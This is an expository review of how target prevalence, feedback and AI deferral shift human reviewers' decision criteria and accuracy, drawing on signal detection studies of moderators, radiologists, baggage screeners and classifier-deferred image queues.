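Averages also hide large differences between people. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) describes a memory test by Aminoff and colleagues in which participants knew whether 70% or 30% of the items were targets, meaning items they had studied. The group average looked like probability matching. But some participants almost always answered "target" when 70% were targets and almost never when 30% were, while others answered "target" equally often in both conditions.

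These differences between people are stable. Layher and colleagues tested people on ten days over six weeks and, in another experiment, compared memory tests with visual detection tests. Those who shifted a lot on one occasion or task tended to do so on the others. Personality, motivation and performance on other cognitive tasks didn't explain who shifted. An earlier paper by Layher, Dixit and Miller, *Criterion shifting in recognition memory is a stable cognitive trait*, reports two studies with 39 participants each. The average shift was 1.29 (standard deviation 0.80) when the probabilities changed and 2.00 when the payoffs changed, so rewards don't always move people less than probabilities do.

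People who shift too little seem unwilling rather than unable to use an extreme criterion. Many of them set very demanding standards when Layher and colleagues asked how confident they were. In an experiment by Kantner and colleagues, participants learned that the study phase of a memory test had "malfunctioned", so there were no studied images to remember. The best strategy was then to always give the more advantageous answer, but many participants kept mixing their answers. They may have felt that a test of judgement required them to use their judgement.

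A reviewer whose queue contains almost no violations, or almost only violations, might show a similar reluctance. Because the tendency varies so much between people, the same instruction to "be stricter" could change some team members' thresholds a lot and leave others' unchanged. Two reviewers with equal d′ who agreed closely on the old queue might then start to disagree on the new one.

### Very common targets, and a threshold that lags behind

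Very common targets produce the opposite error from rare ones. When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search, volunteers made more false alarms. They also became much slower to answer "absent" but no faster to answer "present", which fits the two-threshold account.

A high false-alarm rate can be correct here as well. With a d′ of 2, and with misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion at 98% prevalence is about −1.9. An observer who uses it will report a target in about 83% of the few harmless bags. However, some of the false alarms may be educated guesses. A person who has searched a bag and found nothing may still answer "present" because nearly every other bag contained a target. The equivalent in moderation would be removing a post without having found a rule that it breaks. Asking reviewers to mark the violation would expose such guesses.

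Wolfe and Van Wert's other experiment also showed how quickly people adjust. Prevalence changed in a smooth wave, falling from 100% to zero over 500 trials and climbing back over the next 500, so volunteers passed through each level twice. Their criterion lagged behind the current prevalence, so they behaved differently on the way down than on the way up. According to *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), the lag suggests that people based their criterion on the last two or three dozen trials.

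A reviewer who relied on the last 30 cases could notice prevalence falling from 80% to 40%, but could not follow the changes that filters make when prevalence is low. A run of 30 cases contains no target 74% of the time at 1% prevalence and 89% of the time at 0.4%, so the reviewer could hardly tell these queues apart, even with perfect feedback. At 4.7%, only 24% of such runs contain no target, so the change made by a filter that clears negatives should be easier to notice.

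### Learning the prevalence from experience and hearing it from someone else

An organisation can also tell its reviewers how common targets are. Layher and colleagues distinguish strategic shifts, which people make knowingly and at once, from gradual shifts, which people can learn through feedback without noticing. In the research they review, many people lowered their threshold for calling an item a target as soon as they learned that most test items would be targets, while people who didn't know this tended not to shift.

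The prevalence people are told to expect also affects how long they search. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching*, reanalyses two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists who looked for lung lesions in sets of 30 chest X-rays. Every set contained 15 abnormal images, and the researchers varied only the number they announced in advance.

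| Stated prevalence | Average time on a normal image, one study | Average time on a normal image, other study |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 s | 8.5 s |
| 50% | 14.9 s | 14.5 s |
| 73% | 17.1 s | 18.3 s |

In the second of these studies, the radiologists spent about twice as long on a normal image when they believed that most images were abnormal. The actual share of abnormal images never changed, so their expectations must explain the difference.

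Fanshawe models this as a search that ends when finding a target has become unlikely enough. If a person has searched a share s of the possible locations without success, and never overlooks a target where they have looked, the probability that there is still one to find is

(1 − s)p / (1 − sp)

If the probability that a target is present starts at 50%, searching half the image without finding one lowers it only to a third. A person who stops once the probability falls below 5% has to search about 95% of the image if it started at 50%, but only 53% if it started at 10%. The model, fitted to the radiologists' times, implies that they stopped when the probability was a little under 20%. They would have covered 93–97% of the possible locations at the highest stated prevalence and only 45–56% at the lowest.

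These percentages are estimates from a model, not measurements of where the radiologists looked. The model assumes a steady pace, no recognition errors and the same stopping point in every condition. But the stopping point can't be the same in all settings. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have cancer, the probability of cancer is below 20% before the radiologist starts looking, yet radiologists still search the images. Their stopping point presumably depends on the stakes and what the job requires, as the best criterion does.

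Small differences in wording can also matter. Wolfe describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues in which every display contained at least one target. Observers who read that there would be "up to two" targets made more errors than those who read "one or two", because the first wording allowed for displays with none. A queue name such as "high risk" may work in the same way, since it suggests how common targets are, even if the manager who chose it didn't intend that.

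An accurate statement of how common targets are can spare reviewers from having to learn this slowly and unreliably, but it may become outdated when the operator changes the filter. The X-ray studies suggest that reviewers who are told too low a figure will cut their searches short even when their images contain plenty of abnormalities.

### What reviewers carry over from an earlier queue

Wolfe's 2022 study tested whether the prevalence in one set of cases affects decisions in the next. On a phone app, 803 people, including medical students, doctors and novices, judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, and either 20% or 50% were melanomas. Participants received feedback on every answer or none at all. They could do up to four blocks a day for six days, which produced 2,080 usable pairs of consecutive blocks.

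When people received feedback, they were more conservative after a block with 20% melanomas and more liberal after a block with 50%. These shifts in criterion were small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Blocks without feedback had almost no effect on the next one, and d′ changed little in any condition.

Wolfe suggests that people react to the kinds of error that feedback reveals. When melanomas are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people report fewer melanomas. At 50% prevalence, they behave as if they were missing too many, and report more. If people adjusted until misses and false alarms were equally common, they would report as many targets as there really were, which is called probability matching. Wolfe doesn't propose that rule, but any rule based on counting errors doesn't account for how much harm each kind does.

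The carry-over didn't fade measurably. It was similar in the first and second halves of the next block, and it remained in pairs of blocks more than two hours apart, some of them days apart. Wolfe compares it to learning a fact, such as the capital of Sweden. The persistence is hard to explain if people base their criterion on the last few dozen trials, because the criterion should then have adapted by the second half of an 80-image block. People may keep a long-term impression of how common targets are and adjust it to recent experience, but the study wasn't designed to test this. The evidence that the effect lasts is also weaker than a measured duration would be, because it is only the absence of a clear decline in noisy data.

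Other experiments make some carry-over more plausible. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, the average criterion was 0.53 after a block in which 20% of trials had a target and 0.20 after a block in which 80% did. Carry-over can also occur between tasks that people alternate. *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016) mixed two searches, one with a prevalence of 10%, 50% or 90% and the other always at 50%. The first search affected performance on the second only when the items looked the same.

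Reviewers who switch between a filtered queue and a queue of user reports, for example, may therefore carry their threshold from one queue to the other, especially if the posts look alike. They may also keep an old threshold for some time after the operator changes the filter. Wolfe's participants did short blocks of one simple task, and only one identified as a dermatologist, so it is unclear how long an old threshold would persist in a working day of several hundred cases.

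### When an AI second reader comments on the decision

Prevalence also affects how useful a second opinion is. Wolfe's group has run experiments in which people classify arrays of coloured shapes as "bad" or "not bad", a stand-in for decisions such as whether to recall a patient. In one condition, a simulated AI judges each case and alerts the person only if it disagrees, after which they can change their answer. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the preregistration for a later experiment, reports that people did better with the AI than alone when 50% of cases were bad, but significantly worse than alone when 10% were. The later experiment was designed to test 12 people at prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%. Its registry entry lists it as completed but gives no results, so the evidence for the reversal is the preregistration's brief summary of small earlier experiments.

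The preregistered hypothesis is that the AI's objections are less often right when bad cases are rare. This is plausible given the simulated AI's d′ of 2.2 and criterion of 0.5, which mean it flags about 73% of bad cases and 5% of good ones. Suppose the person has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, and makes errors independently of the AI. When the AI objects to a case the person has passed, it will be right about 71% of the time at 50% prevalence but only 22% of the time at 10%. A person who keeps accepting those objections will turn many correct answers into false alarms.

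Part of the problem is that the AI's criterion is fixed. If misses and false alarms are equally serious and d′ is 2.2, the best criterion is 0.5 when about 25% of cases are bad. It rises to about 1.0 when 10% are bad, so a second reader tuned for one queue can flag too many cases in another.

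## How a reviewer's idea of the category drifts without clear examples or feedback

In most of the experiments described so far, people either learned whether their answers were right or had some idea of how common targets were, and they became more cautious about reporting targets when targets were rare. Without that information, people often become less cautious as clear targets disappear, and report milder cases that they would previously have passed. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. A moderator affected by it might start removing rude posts as harassment once software has taken the worst harassment out of the queue.

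### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* and demonstrated it in seven studies. In the first, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether the dot was blue. They received no feedback. The colours ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there.

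The first group judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. By the end, the second group was using "blue" for dots they had earlier called not blue, mostly shades from the middle of the range.

Levari and colleagues then tried several ways of preventing the drift. They told people that blue dots would become less common, asked them to judge each colour consistently, offered $10 to the five most consistent participants, and made the drop sudden instead of gradual. The drift appeared every time, though the bonus helped a little. In the statistical model, the coefficient for drift relative to the stable group was 22 under ordinary instructions, 28 when people were asked to be consistent, and 15 when they could also win the bonus. When blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%, people called fewer of the middle shades blue.

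The effect also occurred with more complex judgements. After threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. In the last study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were ones that an online panel had rated unethical. When that share fell to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. This is the closest of the tasks to content moderation, because it involves reading short texts and applying a standard with unclear boundaries.

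The size of the drift is hard to express as a single percentage because the results are curves and model coefficients. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a shift of 0.6 standard deviations in a pilot of a similar dot task. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports small effects in the same direction when people judged which symptoms amount to mental illness. The drift may also depend on age. Levari's participants were students with average ages between 18 and 23, and *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger) notes that some people, particularly older adults, don't show the effect.

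Widening a concept is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist shouldn't start to count harmless spots as tumours when tumours become rare. They didn't calculate d′ or c, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Many moderation rules have similarly vague boundaries, but a platform that wants to apply the same rule all year needs its reviewers to keep interpreting it the same way.

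### Why feedback reverses the shift

The low-prevalence effect narrows people's idea of a target, while concept change widens it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that which way the idea shifts depends on what people can monitor. People always have a rough sense of how often they answer "yes", but they need feedback to know which errors they are making.

When prevalence changes, a reviewer's threshold can move either way, depending on whether they notice how often they say "yes" or see their errors. At 50% prevalence, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion reports a target in half of all cases, and their errors are evenly split between misses and false alarms. If prevalence drops to 10% and their criterion stays the same, they report a target in only 23% of cases, and 90% of their errors are false alarms. If they notice only that they now say "yes" less often, they may conclude that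 they have become too strict. To get back to saying "yes" half the time, they would have to lower their criterion to about −0.9, where they would flag 45% of the harmless cases. If they see their errors instead, they will conclude that they are flagging too much, and they would have to raise their criterion to about 0.7 to make misses and false alarms equally common. Few people would go all the way to either extreme.

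Lyu and colleagues had people judge whether dots were blue, with feedback on every answer for 600 dots and no feedback for another 600. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots, and participants weren't told about the change. After the drop, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots of every shade blue when they had feedback, but called more dots blue when they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others (d′) stayed largely the same.

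An experiment with 48 people and shapes ranging from rounded to bumpy gave similar results, except among people who did the feedback condition first. They stayed cautious in the condition without feedback, and their threshold did not become more liberal when prevalence fell. Wolfe found a similar carry-over between blocks with skin lesions. In further control experiments, the direction of the shift didn't depend on the colours used, on whether people pressed one key or two, or on whether they saw examples of the categories.

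Most working reviewers get something between these two conditions, such as an audit of a small sample or an appeal decided weeks later. Lyu and colleagues didn't test delayed or partial feedback. Appeals may overrepresent wrongful removals, since people whose posts were wrongly removed have a reason to complain, while many missed violations never come up again. Reviewers who learn about their mistakes mainly through appeals could therefore become more reluctant to remove posts, even if their missed violations far outnumber their wrongful removals.

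### When removing feedback only stops the conservative shift

Lack of feedback doesn't always make people more willing to say they've found a target. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, judge photographs of white blood cells. Blast cells, which are often a sign of blood cancers such as leukaemia, made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the next 240, both with and without feedback. With feedback, both groups became less willing to identify a cell as a blast when blasts became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's willingness changed significantly.

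| Average criterion without feedback | 50% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, no-feedback condition first | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices, after the feedback condition | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Professionals, no-feedback condition first | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals, after the feedback condition | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Three of the four changes are slightly liberal. Each row comes from only 9 to 13 people, and prevalence fell less than it did in the dot experiments, so the study could easily have missed a modest liberal shift. The study supports the claim that the conservative shift disappears without feedback more strongly than the claim that concept change doesn't happen with medical images.

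The professionals who began without feedback were already conservative at 50% prevalence. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they brought this caution from work in which blast cells are less common. They also describe how many large hospitals filter cases. An automated analyser screens blood samples first, technologists see a set richer in abnormal cells, and pathologists see a richer one still. Everyone involved may know that abnormal cells are rarer in the original population than in their own queue. A reviewer who keeps the original rate in mind could be too cautious for the filtered cases, even if no feedback encouraged that caution.

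Results from other tasks are mixed. Fingerprint examiners in a study by Growns and Kukucka became more conservative with feedback and didn't shift without it. In three face-matching studies that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review, people who got no feedback became more liberal in one, slightly more liberal in another, and didn't change significantly in the third. Lyu and colleagues suggest that concept change is strongest when a category has no clear standard. Someone who reliably recognises targets can work out from their own answers that targets have become rare, but someone unsure where the category ends can't tell whether targets have become rarer or their judgement has become stricter.

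A recent visual-search experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts and gave up sooner when Ts were rare. Among the 98 who received no feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search times, but false alarms increased when Ts were rare.

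Cox interprets those false alarms as concept change, but it seems unlikely that anyone's idea of the letter T became broader. As Cox also proposes, people may instead have guessed "present" more often because they suspected they were missing targets. That should normally reduce misses as well as add false alarms, though, and misses didn't change reliably here. So lack of feedback can lead to extra false alarms even when everyone agrees on what a target is, but this experiment is weak evidence that the category changed.

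Knowing how common violations are can have the same effect as feedback. A reviewer who knows they are rare may therefore become more selective about what to report, while a colleague on the same queue who doesn't know may start reporting milder cases.

### Judging a case against its neighbours

Monitoring one's own answers is one explanation for concept change. Another is that people judge each case relative to the others they have seen, so removing the clearest ones changes how the rest look. *Range-frequency theory*, which Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, gives a formula for this. It treats a judgement as a compromise between a case's position in the range, from the mildest case to the most severe, and its rank among all the cases:

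judged severity = w × (S − lowest)/(highest − lowest) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

S is the severity of the case, N is the number of cases, and w is the weight on the range. The result goes from 0 for the mildest case to 1 for the most severe. The table applies the formula, with w = 0.5, to a post of severity 5 in four queues of seven posts each.

| Queue | Severities | Range part | Rank part | Judged severity of the post |
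|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 0, 2, 4, **5**, 6, 8, 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One severe post left | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **5**, 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| No severe posts | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **5**, 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No harmless posts | 4, **5**, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who removes any post that seems more severe than 0.6 will keep this borderline post in the full mix but remove it once severe posts are rare or gone. In the last queue, where software has cleared everything harmless, the same post looks mild. A filter that acts on obvious violations should therefore make reviewers harsher on borderline posts, and one that clears obvious non-violations should make them more lenient, at least when they have no feedback or other fixed standard.

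In the example, one remaining severe post prevents half of the drift because it keeps the top of the range in place. The other half still happens because the borderline post moves up in rank. The dot experiments were similar to the second queue. Even after blue dots became rare, about 39 of the last 650 came from the blue half of the range, yet people's idea of blue still widened. Examples of the categories made no difference in the control experiments that tested them, which is another reason to doubt that a few examples in a manual would keep reviewers' judgement steady. Clear cases probably limit drift only if reviewers keep seeing them, and perhaps only if they are fairly common.

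*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two experiments that reproduced the shift for blue. Range-frequency theory could predict the shift's size and course over time, but a rival model could too, so the fit doesn't establish that the theory is right. In a further, more informative test, people rated how similar colours looked, without sorting them into categories. Their ratings still depended on whether the set was balanced or 90% from one category. Since they gave no "blue" or "not blue" answers, they can't have been trying to keep those answers in balance.

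A simpler possibility is that reviewers judge each case by contrast with the one before it. A borderline post may look worse after a harmless post than after a vicious one. At 50% prevalence, half of the borderline posts come right after a target, but at 6% only about one in 17 does. The average borderline post would therefore look worse at 6%, even to a reviewer who remembered only the last case. Models based on the influence of preceding cases and answers can predict how far people drifted in the dot, face and proposal tasks. The same influences operate when prevalence is steady, so a balanced queue doesn't remove them but only stops them from all pushing judgments in one direction.

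The first cases in a session can also affect how reviewers score later ones. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (2013), using the kind of document relevance ratings that researchers use to evaluate search engines. Their 82 participants first rated documents of mostly high, medium or low relevance to a search topic, then a common set. According to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language models, participants who started with less relevant documents tended to give later ones higher scores. Scholer and colleagues found that participants could recalibrate once they saw a wider range of relevance, and advised showing assessors several levels early on. Reviewers who start in a queue with the easy cases already removed may never see that range.

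### A test with images that software had deferred

None of these experiments used cases that software had passed to people. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined which cases deferral methods send to people and then how people judge them.

One study compared three methods for choosing which cases a classifier should defer to a human reviewer. Selective Prediction defers the cases in which the classifier is least confident. Compare Confidence also estimates how likely a person is to get each case wrong and compares that with the classifier's confidence. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When each method deferred about 10% of the test images, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare in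 the test images, it would make up 12–16% of the images sent to reviewers.

For three other datasets, Pesenti and colleagues made one class rare in the training data and measured its share of the deferred cases.

| Share of deferred cases from the class made rare in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, Selective Prediction | 53% | 91% |
| Galaxies, Realizable Surrogate | 51% | 90% |
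| Galaxies, Compare Confidence | 46% | 67% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets, all three methods | 47–50% | 90–93% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle, all three methods | 6–7% | 27–33% |

The class was rare in the training data but not in the cases the software sorted afterwards. This could happen on a platform when a new kind of violation spreads before the classifier has been trained on many examples of it. Reviewers would then get a queue made up mostly of that kind of violation.

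In the second part of the research, 226 people recruited online each judged 150 galaxy images that Realizable Surrogate had deferred. They had to decide whether each galaxy was "smooth", fading gradually from its centre, or "non-smooth", with visible features such as spiral arms. They knew that an AI model had passed the images on, but not what mix to expect. They saw six examples of each class and did four practice trials, but never got feedback. Depending on the group, 90%, 50% or 10% of the images were smooth. All groups drew on the same pool of 135 images per class, so each class was equally difficult for every group.

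People did worse on whichever class was in the majority.

| Accuracy on | 90% smooth | 50% smooth | 10% smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall accuracies in those groups. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. Every difference along a row was statistically significant except the one between 72% and 79%.

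The signal detection measures suggest that overall accuracy fell because people's criterion shifted, not because they lost skill. With "smooth" as the target, the group averages give a d′ of about 1.4 with 90% smooth images, 1.4 with 50% and 1.2 with 10%, so people distinguished the two kinds of galaxy about equally well in every group. The criterion moved much more, from 0.39 to 0.10 to −0.21. The more smooth galaxies people saw, the more evidence they demanded before calling one smooth. This lowered overall accuracy because most of the images came from the class on which they had become too strict. Their answers were also far more evenly divided than the images. They called about 57% of images smooth when 90% were, and 39% when 10% were.

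Pesenti and colleagues attribute this to the *test-taker's effect*. A student who has answered "B" four times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt the fifth "B", because they expect the correct answers to be more mixed. Similarly, people who expected a reasonable mix of galaxies may have switched to "non-smooth" after a long run of smooth ones. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked only at trials where people changed from their previous answer. These changes were more often wrong after longer runs of identical answers in the unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced group.

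However, people who ignored runs would produce the same pattern. In the group with 90% smooth images, long runs are more often runs of "smooth", so a change after a long run is more often a change to "non-smooth". About 98% of "smooth" answers in that group were right, but only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were, because so few of the galaxies were non-smooth. If one average observer with these rates judged every image independently, changes of answer would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% of the time after a run of five. In the balanced group, the figure would stay near 75%. The analysis didn't adjust for which class people switched to, so it is little evidence that runs made them doubt themselves.

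Pesenti and colleagues compare the test-taker's effect only with the low-prevalence effect, which predicts more errors on the rare class. They found the opposite, as concept change predicts. Without feedback, people's idea of "smooth" should narrow when smooth galaxies are common and widen when they are rare, as happened with the blue dots. They didn't test this explanation. A gradual drift could still have happened within the first few dozen images, even though accuracy didn't change noticeably from one block of 50 images to the next.

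The two explanations overlap if concept change comes from people trying to keep their "yes" answers at a familiar rate, because that is also a way of matching an expected mix. They differ if it comes from how the images look next to one another. An experiment could separate them by showing two groups the same unbalanced mixes, 90% smooth for one and 10% for the other, during a task unrelated to smoothness, such as judging whether each galaxy lies left or right of centre. Both groups would then classify an identical, evenly mixed set, after being told that it is even. Both would expect the same mix of answers, and neither would have earlier "smooth" answers to balance. If the first group still called fewer galaxies smooth than the second, the earlier images must have changed the participants' standard.

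Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. This should help if the problem is a mistaken expectation, but it may not be enough if the cases themselves shift the reviewers' standard. Levari's participants drifted even when they were told that blue dots would become less common, though they weren't given the actual percentages.

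## Whether cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people

In the galaxy experiment, every group judged equally difficult images, and only the mix of classes differed. A real filter also removes the cases that are easy for the software, but this makes the queue harder for people only if those cases are easy for them too.

### How shared difficulty lowers d′

Suppose each case produces two measures of evidence that it is a target, the reviewer's impression and the software's score. Both are higher on average for targets. Filtering lowers the reviewer's d′ only if the two are also positively correlated *within* each class, for example if the harmless posts that get high scores from the software also tend to look suspicious to the reviewer.

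A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion reports 84% of targets and 16% of non-targets in the full set. If the software clears obvious negatives, as in the earlier example, the queue keeps 97% of the targets but only the 20% of non-targets with the highest scores. Those non-targets score 1.40 standard deviations above the average non-target. If the correlation within each class is 0.5, the reviewer's evidence for them rises by half that amount, 0.70. Nearly all the targets stay, so their average rises by only 0.04. The gap between the averages therefore shrinks from 2 to about 1.34. The spread of the evidence within classes also shrinks by about 6%, so d′, the gap in standard deviations, falls to about 1.4.

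The table shows the results for other correlations if the reviewer keeps the same cut-off.

| Correlation within each class | Hit rate in the queue | False-alarm rate in the queue | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 23% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 37% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 56% | 1.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the false-alarm rate more than doubles, although the reviewer hasn't changed. The measured criterion, c, also drops from 0 to about −0.36, because the midpoint from which it is measured has moved up while the reviewer's cut-off has stayed the same. A manager who compared the figures from before and after the filter could wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become less skilled and less cautious.

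A filter that removes obvious positives mostly lowers the hit rate instead. If it removes the 60% of targets with the highest scores and the correlation is again 0.5, the reviewer's hit rate falls from 84% to 72% while the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, so d′ falls to about 1.6. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of the targets that reach them even without the low-prevalence effect.

### How often people and software struggle with the same cases

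The correlation between what is hard for machines and what is hard for people varies a lot between tasks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared 13 image classifiers with three sets of human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. People were right about 82% of the time and the classifiers 85–90%. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence (a regression slope of 1.00), but people's accuracy hardly depended on the classifiers' confidence (a slope of 0.11). People were more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence.

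The relation looked stronger when Liu and colleagues sorted images by how long people took to label them or how much people disagreed. Both people and classifiers did worse on the images that were hard by those measures. The difference probably arises because many of one person's mistakes are slips that have little to do with the image, while disagreement among 47 or more people shows that an image is ambiguous. So software will probably do worse on an image that most people find hard, but its low confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular person will get an image wrong.

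Across different kinds of task, human and machine accuracy can even be negatively correlated. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compares people with 18 AI models on short questions. The correlation across 19 question types was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models had trouble with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. This is encouraging for an organisation that can divide work by type, but less relevant to a queue in which reviewers answer the same question about every case.

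*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 between what people and models found difficult when judging physical events in videos. On the videos that most people got wrong, people scored 31% and one model scored 50%. Guessing would also score close to 50%, so the model's higher score doesn't mean that it understood those videos better.

Confidence filters also depend on the software having low confidence when it is wrong. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes images that are simple for people but hard for a classifier, which are ideal cases to defer. But it also describes an image of a truck without a cabin that the classifier confidently labelled a ship, so a confidence filter would never send it to a person.

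### How well people do on deferred cases

In the wildlife-camera study, the software correctly classified 97.8% of the images it kept, but only 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 of the deferred images, chosen so that the software was right on exactly half. Without any information about the software, people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a broader set of images, the project's original volunteers had each been right about 96% of the time. The volunteers' experience may explain some of that gap, but the gap is so large that experience probably doesn't explain all of it.

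People also tended to fail on the same images as the software. When they couldn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Weighting these figures by the software's 57.7% accuracy on all deferred images gives an estimated accuracy of about 60% for people, barely better than the software.

Accuracy rose to 61.9% when Bondi and colleagues told people that the software had deferred an image but didn't show them its prediction. The researchers suspect that people inferred the image was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't record how long people took. When people saw only the software's prediction, their accuracy fell to 41.9% on images where it was wrong, which is worse than guessing.

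Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite pattern, because their software chose cases differently. It delegated an image when it estimated that a person was more likely than the software to classify it correctly. The 196 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and airplane. Those given delegated images got about 84% right, whether or not they knew about the delegation, compared with 67% for those given a random sample. The software would have scored 60% on the delegated images.

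Combined accuracy was 80%, compared with 76% for the software alone. These figures imply that the software delegated about 17% of the images, and that people would have scored only about 64% on the ones it kept. So the images sent to people in this study were easier for them than the full set. To build such a queue, an operator needs a record of how people judged similar cases, so the software can learn which ones people find easy. A filter based only on the software's own confidence can't select cases this way.

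People who were given delegated images were also more satisfied with the task, at about 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.35 for the others, and more confident in their abilities. Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence explains part of the improvement in accuracy. But participants rated their confidence after labelling the images, so easier images could have raised both confidence and accuracy. The result is weak evidence that delegation itself motivates people, and it does not indicate that reviewers would enjoy a queue of cases they find hard.

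### When the message changes the decision

Deferral can also change people's decisions when the cases stay the same. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had 259 clinicians treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients were based on real records. Each could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. Clinicians first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the other half, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions likely to be wrong.

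The table shows results for the conditions the AI mostly got wrong. A false negative here means not giving a treatment the patient needed.

| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought false positives back to their level without AI, but clinicians still left more patients untreated. By the formulas used earlier, d′ was about 0.75 for clinicians alone, 0.1 with wrong predictions and 0.4 with deferral. These values are rough because the confidence intervals around the error rates are wide. Accuracy with deferral was 55%, not significantly lower than the 62% for clinicians alone.

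Before they could continue, the clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to conditions for which they saw a prediction. In an exploratory comparison, false negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools may help, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

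This experiment is a best case for the filter, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The clinicians also still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient, so the results may not apply to a queue in which software sends people whole cases without any predictions.

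### The case for automating the confident decisions

Filtering saves time and can improve the combined accuracy of people and AI. In the wildlife project, people would check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000. At ten seconds per image, that would take less than three hours, while looking at every image for one second would take about 30 hours. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people chose which cases to delegate to the AI.

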